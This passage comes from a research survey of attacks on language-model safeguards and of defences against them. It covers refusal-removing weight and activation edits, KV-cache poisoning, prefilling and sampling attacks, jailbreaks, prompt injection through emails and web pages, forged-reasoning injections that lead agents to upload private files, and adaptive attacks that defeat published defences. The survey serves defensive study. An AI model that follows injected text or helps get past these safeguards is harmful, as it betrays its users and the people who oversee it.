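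A method that searches for a weight edit without first choosing a direction gave a different ranking. It left the older Gemma model refusing 27% of the prompts and the newer one 0.6%, but in the larger Qwen pair, refusals rose from 6% in the older model to 40% in the newer one. Most of these figures come from a single run with a limited search. Others had already published an edited version of the newer OLMo model that refused only 0.7%, compared with 10.8% for Young's most successful edit. Apparent resistance may therefore partly reflect how long the attacker searched.

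### Steering for harmless purposes

Steering can weaken refusals even when the person doing it has no such aim. As a simplified example, suppose a model refuses whenever the activations h measure more than 3 along r. Adding a steering vector v with strength m changes that measurement to

r · h + m(r · v)

Suppose r is (1, 0) and the model refuses a harmful request that measures 5 along r. A museum that wants tidily formatted answers for its information screens then steers the model with v = (−0.6, 0.8) at strength 4. This lowers the measurement by 2.4, from 5 to 2.6, and the model complies.

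Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested this kind of accident on three older open-weight models. They made one steering vector from harmless requests only, to reduce unnecessary refusals. It raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B answered from 2% to 38.5%. Another vector, which only encouraged answers in JSON, a structured format, raised the share from 0% to 11.5% in Llama 2 7B. When the researchers also used an automated jailbreak method, Llama 2 7B answered 77% of harmful requests without steering, 88.75% with steering towards JSON, and 95% with steering to reduce refusals.

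The size of the effect depends largely on the angle between the steering vector and the refusal direction. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits such as openness and flattery. Depending on the trait, jailbreaks succeeded up to 57 percentage points more often or up to 50 points less often. In five of the six models, the vector's similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in one of the jailbreak tests. Removing the part of the vector along that direction reduced the effect on safety, which supports a causal link.

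A developer can apply this result by removing the refusal part of a steering vector before using it. Xiong and colleagues also had some early success including harmful prompts when calculating the vector. They recommend repeating safety tests whenever the vector, its strength or the layers it acts on change.

### How much control activations give

An attacker who controls activations has far more to work with than one who can only choose tokens. Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured the difference by trying to make models produce a sequence of tokens chosen in advance. The longest sequence that succeeded about half the time followed a simple rule,

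t = κa

where a is the number of input tokens whose activations the attacker controls, t is the number of output tokens the attacker can dictate, and κ depends on the model.

In a model with 70 million parameters, κ was 24.2, so an attacker could dictate about 24 output tokens by changing the activations of one input token. When Fort replaced the input tokens themselves, κ was about 0.12, so dictating one output token required replacing about eight input tokens.

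Much of this gap comes from how much information each attacker controls. One token's activations in that model consist of 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, while choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 conveys only about 15.6 bits. Tokens were more effective per bit, however, as an attacker needed about 8 bits of input to control one bit of output through tokens, compared with 22 through activations. Fort suggests this is because training exposed the model to tokens but not to such activations.

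The models had at most 2.8 billion parameters, and none was a safety-trained chat model, so the experiments do not measure how easily an attacker could overcome refusals. The search chose replacement tokens one at a time, so it could have missed better combinations. However, some systems convert images or retrieved documents directly into activations, and people who supply these inputs may be able to influence the activations without running the model.

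### Altering the stored context

As a model processes text, its software stores two lists of numbers for each token in each layer, a key and a value. The key determines how much later tokens attend to that token, and the value is what they receive from it. This key-value cache means the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Changing the cache in effect changes what the model has read, but leaves the visible prompt the same.

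In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025) used harmless topics to show that overwriting part of a model's cache can change what it writes about. While Qwen 3 models were explaining how to make espresso, the researchers replaced part of the cache with cache data from an explanation of how stars live and die. The topic clearly changed in 64 of 324 test settings, and only when the overwrite affected every layer. Some models switched at once, others wrote about coffee for a while first, and some produced only repetitive text. The attack requires permission to write to the cache, which ordinary users don't have.

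Sharing a cache can give ordinary users indirect access to it. A token's key and value depend on everything before it, so conventional systems reuse them only if all the preceding text is identical. Some newer systems save time by reusing them wherever the same passage appears, and *HijackKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) exploits this. For example, an attacker could submit a museum's public visitor guide with carefully chosen text in front of it. That text then influences the keys and values stored for the guide. If another user's prompt includes the guide, the system may load those keys and values, even though the attacker's text appears nowhere in the prompt.

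The attack succeeded 94% of the time on average with a single attempt, and it could still work when the system recalculated half of the reused tokens. A filter that reads the victim's prompt would find nothing suspicious. But the attack works only if the provider shares the cache between users and reuses passages regardless of what came before them. Keeping a separate cache for each customer would prevent it, as would reusing a passage only when the text before it is the same, but either change would make the service slower.

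*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) lists other attacks on caches. Some flip bits in shared parts of the cache, and others use response times to work out what other users have asked. The paper also reports that a model's written reasoning can still influence its answers through the cache after the system has discarded the text.

### Using activations for defence

Some defences that use activations are separate steps in the software, so anyone who runs the model themselves can switch them off. Others are part of the weights, so removing them requires an attack.

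#### Defences that run alongside the model

A probe calculates a score such as w · h + b from the activations h and raises an alarm if the score is too high. This takes little extra compute, because the model has already calculated h, and some providers use probes as part of their filters. But an attacker can look for inputs that produce both harmful answers and harmless-looking activations. Bailey and colleagues reported in 2024 that such attacks could often reduce a probe's detection rate from 100% to 0% while 90% of the jailbreaks still worked.

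A probe's accuracy also depends on which tokens it reads. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. Activations at these tokens distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones much better than activations at the answer's own tokens. Probing them could help a provider stop an answer after the model has begun to comply with a harmful request.

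Steering can also strengthen refusals. Adding the refusal direction to the activations for every prompt would make the model refuse harmless requests too. *AlphaSteer* (2025) instead multiplies the activations by a matrix whose output is close to zero for ordinary prompts and pushes the model towards refusal for harmful ones. It stopped a jailbreak that got unsafe content from the unsteered model, but its effect on larger models is unknown.

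#### Defences trained into the weights

Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues combined with data filtering, trains a model so that its activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original ones, while its activations on harmless text stay the same. Zou and colleagues reported strong results with it in 2024. Later that year, Schwinn and Geisler used soft prompts (freely chosen vectors in place of tokens) to make models trained this way give harmful answers to every test request, so circuit breaking does not cover soft-prompt attacks.

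Latent adversarial training, a form of which also removed backdoors, trains the weights against the most damaging small change to the activations, δ:

minimise over W the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(h + δ)

The limit ε matters because training never includes larger changes. ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training) avoids the computationally intensive search for δ by removing the refusal direction during training and teaching the model to refuse without it. In the results Young collects, ReFAT reduced the success rate of attacks that remove this direction in Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%.

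Other defences make the direction harder to find. In one test, adding decoy directions lowered the success rate of an automated weight edit from 88.7% to 18%. This is promising, but a method that doesn't estimate a direction may get past these defences. Defences against fine-tuning, such as TAR, help little here. In one model, attempts to remove refusals succeeded 79% to 98% of the time with such defences, compared with 99% without them.

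Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, took another approach. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. For these models, the team paired each plain request with a version disguised by a jailbreak, or with a prompt injection added. They then trained the model to reduce

‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

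at every layer, where h₀ comes from the original model. They apply this only at the last tokens before the reasoning starts, typically about six. The model should then treat the disguised request in the same way as the plain one.

The researchers tested five models with attackers trained against each defended model. These attackers jailbroke the undefended models almost every time, but almost never succeeded against three of the defended ones. Results on prompt injection were more mixed. The attack still succeeded 37.0% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 57.4% when the researchers trained the model on written answers instead. Against fixed attacks, training on written answers had protected that model better. Neither method protected the Gemma 4 model well.

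The defended models usually still refused when the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with arguments for compliance. But someone who can alter activations can undo the defence. The researchers found a direction in the activations that separated the defended Qwen3 8B from the original, and subtracting enough of it made the defended model comply with most jailbreaks. They found it by comparing the two versions, so an attacker with only the defended one would need another way to find it. They did not test attackers who use the model's weights to design prompts.

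### Why refusal depends on the first few tokens

Changing how a program picks tokens is even simpler than changing activations. It works largely because safety training often affects the start of an answer much more than the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they compared safety-trained models with the versions from before that training, the next-token probabilities differed most at the first few tokens of a harmful answer.

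Even a model without safety training can look safe if its answers start with a refusal. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. Starting its answers with an apology and a refusal reduced this to 2.1%, because text that begins that way seldom goes on to help.

The table uses invented probabilities to show what happens when someone asks a model how to pick a lock and prefills its answer with "Sure".

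| First token | Probability before prefilling | Probability after prefilling | Chance that the rest of the answer helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (as in "I cannot") | 0.98 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Sure | 0.02 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Chance of a helpful answer overall | 0.028 | 0.90 | |

The 0.028 is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.90. In this example, safety training has made "Sure" unlikely but has hardly changed what follows it.

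Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training methods cause this problem. People who write example answers do not write ones that begin with harmful instructions and then turn into refusals. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always starts with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training has few chances to correct what comes next.

The first tokens also help explain why a few fine-tuning examples can undo safety training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples, its predictions for the early tokens changed most. Penalising large changes to its predictions for the first five tokens reduced the rate of harmful answers from 88.9% to 4.6%. Models fine-tuned on ordinary tasks mostly learned them about as well with the penalty as without it. A company that offers fine-tuning could apply the penalty, but people who train the model on their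 own machines can leave it out.

### Attacks through decoding

#### Sampling settings

A program can exploit a rare refusal failure by repeating the request many times. With the probabilities above, 20 independent tries have a 33% chance of producing at least one answer that starts with "Sure". Raising the temperature to 2 increases that token's probability from 0.02 to 0.125, and the chance of at least one such answer in 20 tries to 93%.

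In 2023, Huang and colleagues got harmful answers to more than 95% of requests from several open-weight models of the time by trying many sampling settings and keeping the most harmful result. Qi and colleagues later used the same method on Llama 2 7B and succeeded with 54.9% of requests in one test set and 84.3% in another. These figures apply to a patient attacker who can recognise a useful answer among many failures, and they do not mean that most answers at unusual settings are harmful.

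#### Prefilling

An attacker who can prefill the response doesn't have to rely on the model generating a favourable first token. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, tested prefilling on six commercial models whose interfaces allowed it at the time. They either used one fixed opening for all 520 harmful requests or had another language model revise the opening after each failure. They also tested an existing method that rewrites the request, both alone and combined with revised openings. The table shows the percentage of requests for which another model judged the attack successful.

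| Model | Fixed opening | Revised opening | Rewritten request | Rewritten request and revised opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 57.1 | 99.6 | 81.5 | 99.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.7 | 87.8 | 76.4 | 96.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 36.5 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 93.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.0 | 99.2 | 89.6 | 99.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0 | 12.2 | 63.7 | 85.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.1 | 22.7 | 37.7 | 76.9 |

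Both Claude models resisted prefilling much better than the others. Their answers often stopped after a few words, possibly because a separate filter cut them off. But adding a revised opening to a rewritten request roughly doubled the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A test of prefilling alone would have missed this weakness. All six models are now old, so the percentages are better evidence about the method than about current models.

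#### Forced formats and borrowed probabilities

Many interfaces let a developer require an output format. The software then sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero. If a museum's form accepts only "yes" or "no", the model cannot answer "I don't know". In the lock example, a format that rules out "I" as the first token would raise the probability of "Sure" to 1, as prefilling does.

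OpenAI's structured outputs, introduced in 2024, let a model refuse outside the requested format, which removes the simplest version of this problem. Attackers can also put the harmful content in the format description and keep the rest of the prompt harmless. A 2025 paper, *Output Constraints as Attack Surface*, reported a 96.2% success rate for such attacks on open-weight and commercial models, including GPT-4o. A provider's input filter therefore needs to check the format description as well as the messages.

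Someone with full control of decoding can also use probabilities from other models. In weak-to-strong jailbreaking, which Zhao and colleagues described in 2024, the attacker multiplies a large model's probabilities by the ratio of a small unsafe model's probabilities to a small safe model's. Suppose the large model and the small safe model both give "I" a probability of 0.98 and "Sure" 0.02, while the small unsafe model gives the reverse. The multiplication changes the large model's probabilities to 0.02 for "I" and 0.98 for "Sure". The large model needs no training, and Zhao and colleagues reported success rates above 99% on two sets of harmful requests. The attack requires the large model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so it mainly threatens open-weight models.

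### Training refusals that recover

If safety training stops working after the first few tokens, developers can extend it further into the answer. Qi and colleagues did this with 256 artificial examples. Half the time, training started from up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and taught the model to break off and refuse. Ordinary requests in the same training run kept the model's other answers from changing much. The table shows the percentage of attacks on Llama 2 7B that succeeded.

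| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling with 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling with 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised text added to the prompt, first test set | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised text added to the prompt, second test set | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, first test set | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, second test set | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The model's score on a helpfulness test fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The tests are good evidence that the defence works against simple prefilling, but the prefilled text they used resembled the training examples. Li and colleagues' results with revised openings suggest that an attacker who adapts the text could do better. The model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

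*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar benefit from safety training in stages. The paper measures how strongly training suppresses harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens, and the average score across three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models also resisted prefilling better. This protection is in the weights, so someone who runs the model cannot switch it off with a decoding setting, though they can still try to remove it by changing the weights or activations.

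### Limits on API settings

Providers can avoid some of these attacks by not offering the setting they rely on. Li, Hu and colleagues reported that in early 2025 developers could prefill answers from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, but not from OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo. Anthropic removed prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and directed developers who wanted a fixed format to structured outputs. OpenAI had already fixed the temperature and stopped returning token probabilities with its first reasoning models, released in 2024.

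Attackers can use token probabilities to tell whether a small change to a prompt has made a complying answer more likely, even when the model still refuses. Token probabilities can also reveal information about the model's weights. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues used probabilities and logit bias to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

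These limits inconvenience honest developers, who use prefilling to keep answers in a set format and probabilities to judge how certain a model is. A provider could reduce the inconvenience by allowing a setting only within a safe range, or only for customers it has checked. If a provider blocks prefilling completely, customers cannot use that attack through its interface, though a badly designed format option could make it possible again. None of these limits affects open-weight models.

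## Experiments on prompts

Attacks on activations or decoding require some control over the software that runs the model. An attack through the prompt needs only text, which a chat user can type and a stranger can leave in a web page or an email for an assistant to read. A jailbreak exploits gaps in what safety training taught the model to refuse. A prompt injection exploits the model's difficulty in telling whose text it is reading, and it can succeed even when it asks for nothing harmful. (Some authors call jailbreaks "direct prompt injections", which hides this difference.)

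### Why safety training misses some requests

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes jailbreaks partly to competing objectives, and researchers still use its explanation. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing conflicts with the other two aims. One attack tells the model to open its answer with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation. In prefilling, the attacker gets the same effect by writing the start of the answer directly. When Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeable phrase with a plain greeting, the attack lost its effect on GPT-4.

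Prompt attacks can also succeed because of mismatched generalisation, which arises when pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. GPT-4 could read requests written in a standard computer encoding, but its safety training probably contained few or none, so it answered them instead of refusing.

Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests in the study, including all 32 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. The models are long obsolete, but the explanation does not depend on their age. Wei and colleagues point out that a larger model can understand more kinds of disguise, so the mismatch may grow unless safety training grows with the model. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether several disguises together can defeat a model that resists each one alone.

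### An email that asks for something harmless

Suppose a curator asks an assistant only to summarise the morning's email. In one message, a picture framer ends by asking the reader to forward the exhibition schedule to the framer's address. If the assistant sends the schedule, it has followed the framer's instruction instead of the curator's.

Refusal training does not help here, because forwarding a schedule is an ordinary task for an email assistant. If the curator had typed the same sentence, the assistant should have followed it.

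| Request | Typed by the curator | Found in an email |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the exhibition schedule | do it | ignore it |
| Write a computer virus | refuse | ignore it |

Refusal training teaches a model to distinguish the rows of this table, but resisting injection requires it to distinguish the columns, and the wording of the request may be identical in both. If every injection in a test asks for something harmful, the model can refuse each request because it is harmful, without identifying where it came from, so the test can make the model look more resistant to injection than it is.

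*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that avoids this problem. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker used a prompt injection to try to make an agent take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user booked a tutoring session and the attacker tried to make the agent record a blood pressure reading. The attacker was a team of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts per scenario.

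Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted attack in 66% of the scenarios, or 87% when the attacker had only 150 attempts. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each resisted in 1%. The Gemini models ran without the separate defences that Google normally adds. Attacks from a public contest succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. But the attacker in the new test could adapt, so the difference between the two results does not isolate the effect of harmless goals.

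### How a model judges whose text it is reading

The software around a model labels each part of the prompt with a role, such as system (the developer's standing instructions), user, or tool (web pages and other outside data). The model's own written reasoning has a label too. These labels are supposed to determine how much authority the text has. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models rely much more on how the text sounds than on its label.

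Researchers put the same passages of web text under each of five role labels and trained a probe to identify the label from the model's activations. Because the words were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. On average, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's. In four open-weight models, text that sounded like a user but had a tool label still scored between 76% and 88% as user text.

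Ye and colleagues also tested whether an attacker can exploit this by adding forged reasoning to harmful requests. The forgery imitated the style of the model's own reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. Six OpenAI models had complied with at most 4% of the requests without it, even with standard jailbreaks, but they complied with about 60% on average when it was added. Absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones.

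The researchers then had another model reword the forgeries, keeping the argument but removing phrases typical of the target model's reasoning. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, so the argument itself evidently contributed little to the attack's success. The models seem to have treated the text as authoritative because it sounded like their own reasoning, even though it was labelled as user text.

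That experiment was, strictly speaking, a jailbreak, because the forgery was in the user's own message. The same trick also worked in text from a third party, when an agent was summarising a web page that contained a hidden instruction to upload a private file. The plain instruction succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one of the models, but adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

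In a further 1,000 attempts, the instruction stayed the same and only the text around it changed. Attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the instruction least like user text, and 70% of the time when the probe rated it most like user text. Simply stating that the instruction came from the user could raise the rating.

Ye and colleagues conclude that today's models resist injection by memorising known attacks rather than by recognising where text comes from. Their evidence is strong for the models they probed, which had 20 to 120 billion parameters, but the conclusion may not hold for the most resistant models. Gemini 4 Argon ignored many harmless requests, so it cannot have relied only on signs of danger. It may still have learned to recognise the typical wording of an injection.

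Memorising attacks also has a cost. A model that learns to distrust anything resembling reasoning may distrust its own.

### Training a model to resist

Adversarial training can address both jailbreaks and injections, but the model may learn to resist the attacks it was trained on and little else. Nasr and colleagues point to earlier work on image recognition, where models trained on a fixed set of attacks failed against new ones. Lasting gains came only from searching for new attacks throughout training, and only against the kinds of attack the search covered.

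*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI applied this approach on a large scale. An attacking model can change one tool result or a few files that a defending model will read. It tries several versions on the defender and submits the best. The attacker earns a reward if the injection works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. Training updates both models, so each faces a stronger opponent in the next round.

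The resulting attacker, GPT-Red, found more working injections than human testers did in scenarios from an earlier contest. It also discovered on its own that it could forge the defender's reasoning. It hid the forged text in a search result, and the defender treated it as its own thinking. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, its most resistant model at the time, but the paper describes robustness as "far from solved".

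Training on an instruction hierarchy deals more directly with whose text the model should obey. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, ranked the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in web pages or tool results. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example:

- When instructions were compatible, the model learned to follow them together. The researchers split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into pieces, placed these at different levels, and trained the model to write the whole poem.
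- When a lower-ranking instruction conflicted with a higher one, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower one.

Resistance to jailbreaks improved by over 30%, although the training included no jailbreaks. The model also refused or ignored some harmless requests. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method to five levels and treats some violations as more serious than others.

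A hierarchy helps only if the model correctly identifies the level of each piece of text, and role confusion undermines this. The software must also label the text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that a model trained to follow a hierarchy gives more influence to anything under a privileged label. If a program mistakenly puts a stranger's email there, the training increases the email's influence on the model.

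### Marking outside text, and limiting what it can do

Developers can also change the prompt without changing the weights. Spotlighting puts markers around outside text and tells the model to treat it as data. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Paraphrasing uses another model to reword the text. This can break up strings of odd characters that a search program found, but it leaves a request in plain English largely intact. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching both depend on the model continuing to follow the developer's instructions while it reads the attacker's text.

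*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL, a 2025 design in which one model turns the user's request into a short program without reading any outside text. A second model reads the outside text but cannot change the program. If a curator asked for a summary of the morning's messages, the program would fetch them, have the second model summarise each one, and display the results. The program would contain no step for forwarding messages, and nothing written in a framer's email could add one.

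The framer could still put false information in the email. The danger is greater if the curator asks the assistant to send the schedule to the address in the message, because whoever wrote the message then chooses the recipient. CaMeL can track where each piece of data came from and apply rules about its use. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against attacks that plant false data. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 25.0% when CaMeL only separated the two models, and 23.1% when it also tracked data under its normal rules. A strict version that also tracked indirect influences stopped all the attacks. Writing complete rules would be much harder for a real workplace than for a test.

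*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against injections that another model revised after seeing which ones worked. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced success on ordinary tasks the most. Detectors, which try to recognise and remove injections, did much worse than earlier tests had suggested. On GPT-4o-mini, the detector PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let 28.0% of the revised ones succeed.

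How often attacks succeeded also depended on the user's request. Revised attacks got past PIGuard 54.2% of the time when users left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, compared with 17.3% when users specified everything. A malicious item on a to-do list need not look like an attack. Three designs that restrict actions kept the attacks' success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request, but often by allowing the agent only to read, which presumably also prevents it from completing many to-do lists.

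These designs are easier to apply in some settings than in others. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's main idea to agents that run commands on a computer and found no clear reduction in successful attacks, though this result applies only to that adaptation. CaMeL also doesn't defend against jailbreaks, because it treats the user's instructions as trusted.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

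Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked had looked strong in earlier tests. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that 2% of a standard set of injections succeeded against it, and Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no injections. When Nasr and colleagues ran the standard set themselves, as few as 1% of the injections succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

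The team then let attackers revise their text after each attempt. Some attacks used a language model to propose changes and keep the best ones. Others trained an attacking model by trial and error.

| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions or markers | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| Added instructions or markers | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
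| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
| Detectors | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

The hidden checks rely on something the attacker does not know. MELON, for example, runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action. The attacks evaded this check with text that caused the action only when the user's request was present. Against the defences based on training, the attacking model often succeeded by imitating the developer's instructions, which is consistent with role confusion.

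The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The attackers also had advantages that an outsider would often lack, such as access to a detector's confidence scores. The automated attacks were still not the strongest available. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people collectively beat every challenge, while the automated search succeeded on 69% of a selected subset. Nasr and colleagues still see some use for detectors, mainly against unskilled attackers. Later tests of commercial filters are not directly comparable, because those filters combine several safeguards.

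### What a second attempt changes

An attacker does not need much skill to benefit from retrying. In November 2026, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji tested three defences that require no training, along with undefended models, in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. A self-reminder repeats the model's safety obligations after the user's message. Spotlighting marks the message as data. The layered defence does both, then has the model reread its answer separately and withhold it if it looks harmful.

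The attacker was a small language model that had ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests on which it succeeded and, for comparison, the results of a fixed set of prompts.

| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed prompts | Qwen2.5 7B, ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed prompts | Llama 3.1 8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
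| Self-reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Layered | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

Attack success rose by 8 to 40 percentage points, with the largest increase on an undefended model. On defended models, it rose by 8 to 37 points. On Llama, the self-reminder and spotlighting performed almost equally well against the fixed prompts, but after ten attempts spotlighting had failed about twice as often as the self-reminder.

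Most of the increase on Qwen came simply from trying again. In a sample of 100 requests, the attacker beat the layered defence on 48 when it could read the model's replies and on 41 when it could not. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Against the layered defence on Qwen, each attempt had a p = 0.097 chance of success. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k = 10 attempts would be 64%. The actual figure was 45.0%, which suggests that some requests were much harder than others. Making refusals less informative would have helped the provider little here.

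The layered defence still did best on both models, mostly because of the check on the answer. It also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On harmless questions written to resemble harmful ones, wrong refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. An earlier version tried to limit wrong refusals by defending only against prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier failed to flag 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

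### Why fixed prompts overstate coverage

Coverage depends on how a defence handles every prompt an attacker could write, but a fixed test set contains only a few, all written beforehand and usually for another model, without the defence in mind. Developers may have used similar prompts to build the defence, so a good score may show only that it recognises them. A fixed set also doesn't test whether an attacker could succeed by revising a prompt that failed.

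A low attack success rate may have nothing to do with the defence. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so any defence they added would have looked very effective. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 272 studies and adds its own experiments, found that some attacks failed because the model could not carry out the disguised request, while in other cases a defence turned a safe answer into a harmful one. The measured success rate also depended on what the researchers told the automated judge to look for. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) found that the best detector changed from one kind of test to another.

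### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

Defenders can reply that a defence need not stop every attack to be useful. Bayoumi and colleagues say that their layered defence is meant to make attacks harder, not impossible. The effort an attack takes can differ widely between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models by prompt injection and hide the attack from the user. Every model failed sometimes, but the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% (about one in 200) for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% (about one in 12) for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

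This difference matters most when attempts are risky or scarce. A provider can close the account of someone who sends hundreds of harmful requests. A person who hides an instruction in an email may have only one chance and may never learn whether it worked. Participants in the contest had an easier task because they could see the conversation and try again.

However, an attacker can often practise on a private account with the same assistant and send only the version that works. Some strategies can also be reused, including ones from the contest that worked in 21 of its 41 scenarios. In the tests by Bayoumi and colleagues, attacking one request took only about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

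Attacks also become easier as attacking models improve. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. It resisted in 87 when the attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon. A developer who relies on attacks being difficult would therefore have to measure that difficulty again whenever a stronger attacking model becomes available.

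## Experiments that attack one defended model at several points

A defence that holds at one intervention point may fail at another. A few research teams have tested for this by attacking the same defended model at several points. This measures coverage more directly than comparing separate studies, which usually also differ in model, test questions and attacker.

### Eleven attacks on unlearned knowledge

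Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge of weapons-related biology from Llama 3 8B. They saved eight versions of the model during training with each method and added a TAR model published by its developers, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to restore the knowledge in 11 ways.

Five attacks changed only the prompt. A program searched for effective text in three of them, a language model wrote the text in the fourth, and a person wrote it in the fifth. The other six were tampering attacks. One altered the vectors that represent the input tokens, one altered the activations in a middle layer, and one deleted the 15% of weights that mattered least. Three fine-tuned the model, on unrelated encyclopedia text or on biology papers. Each attack had to be a single change that worked for any question, so it could not succeed by forcing one particular answer.

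The table gives the share of questions about dangerous biology that the models answered correctly. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 0.25. The last column gives ratings, from 0 to 1, of the unattacked model's longer written answers.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
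| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

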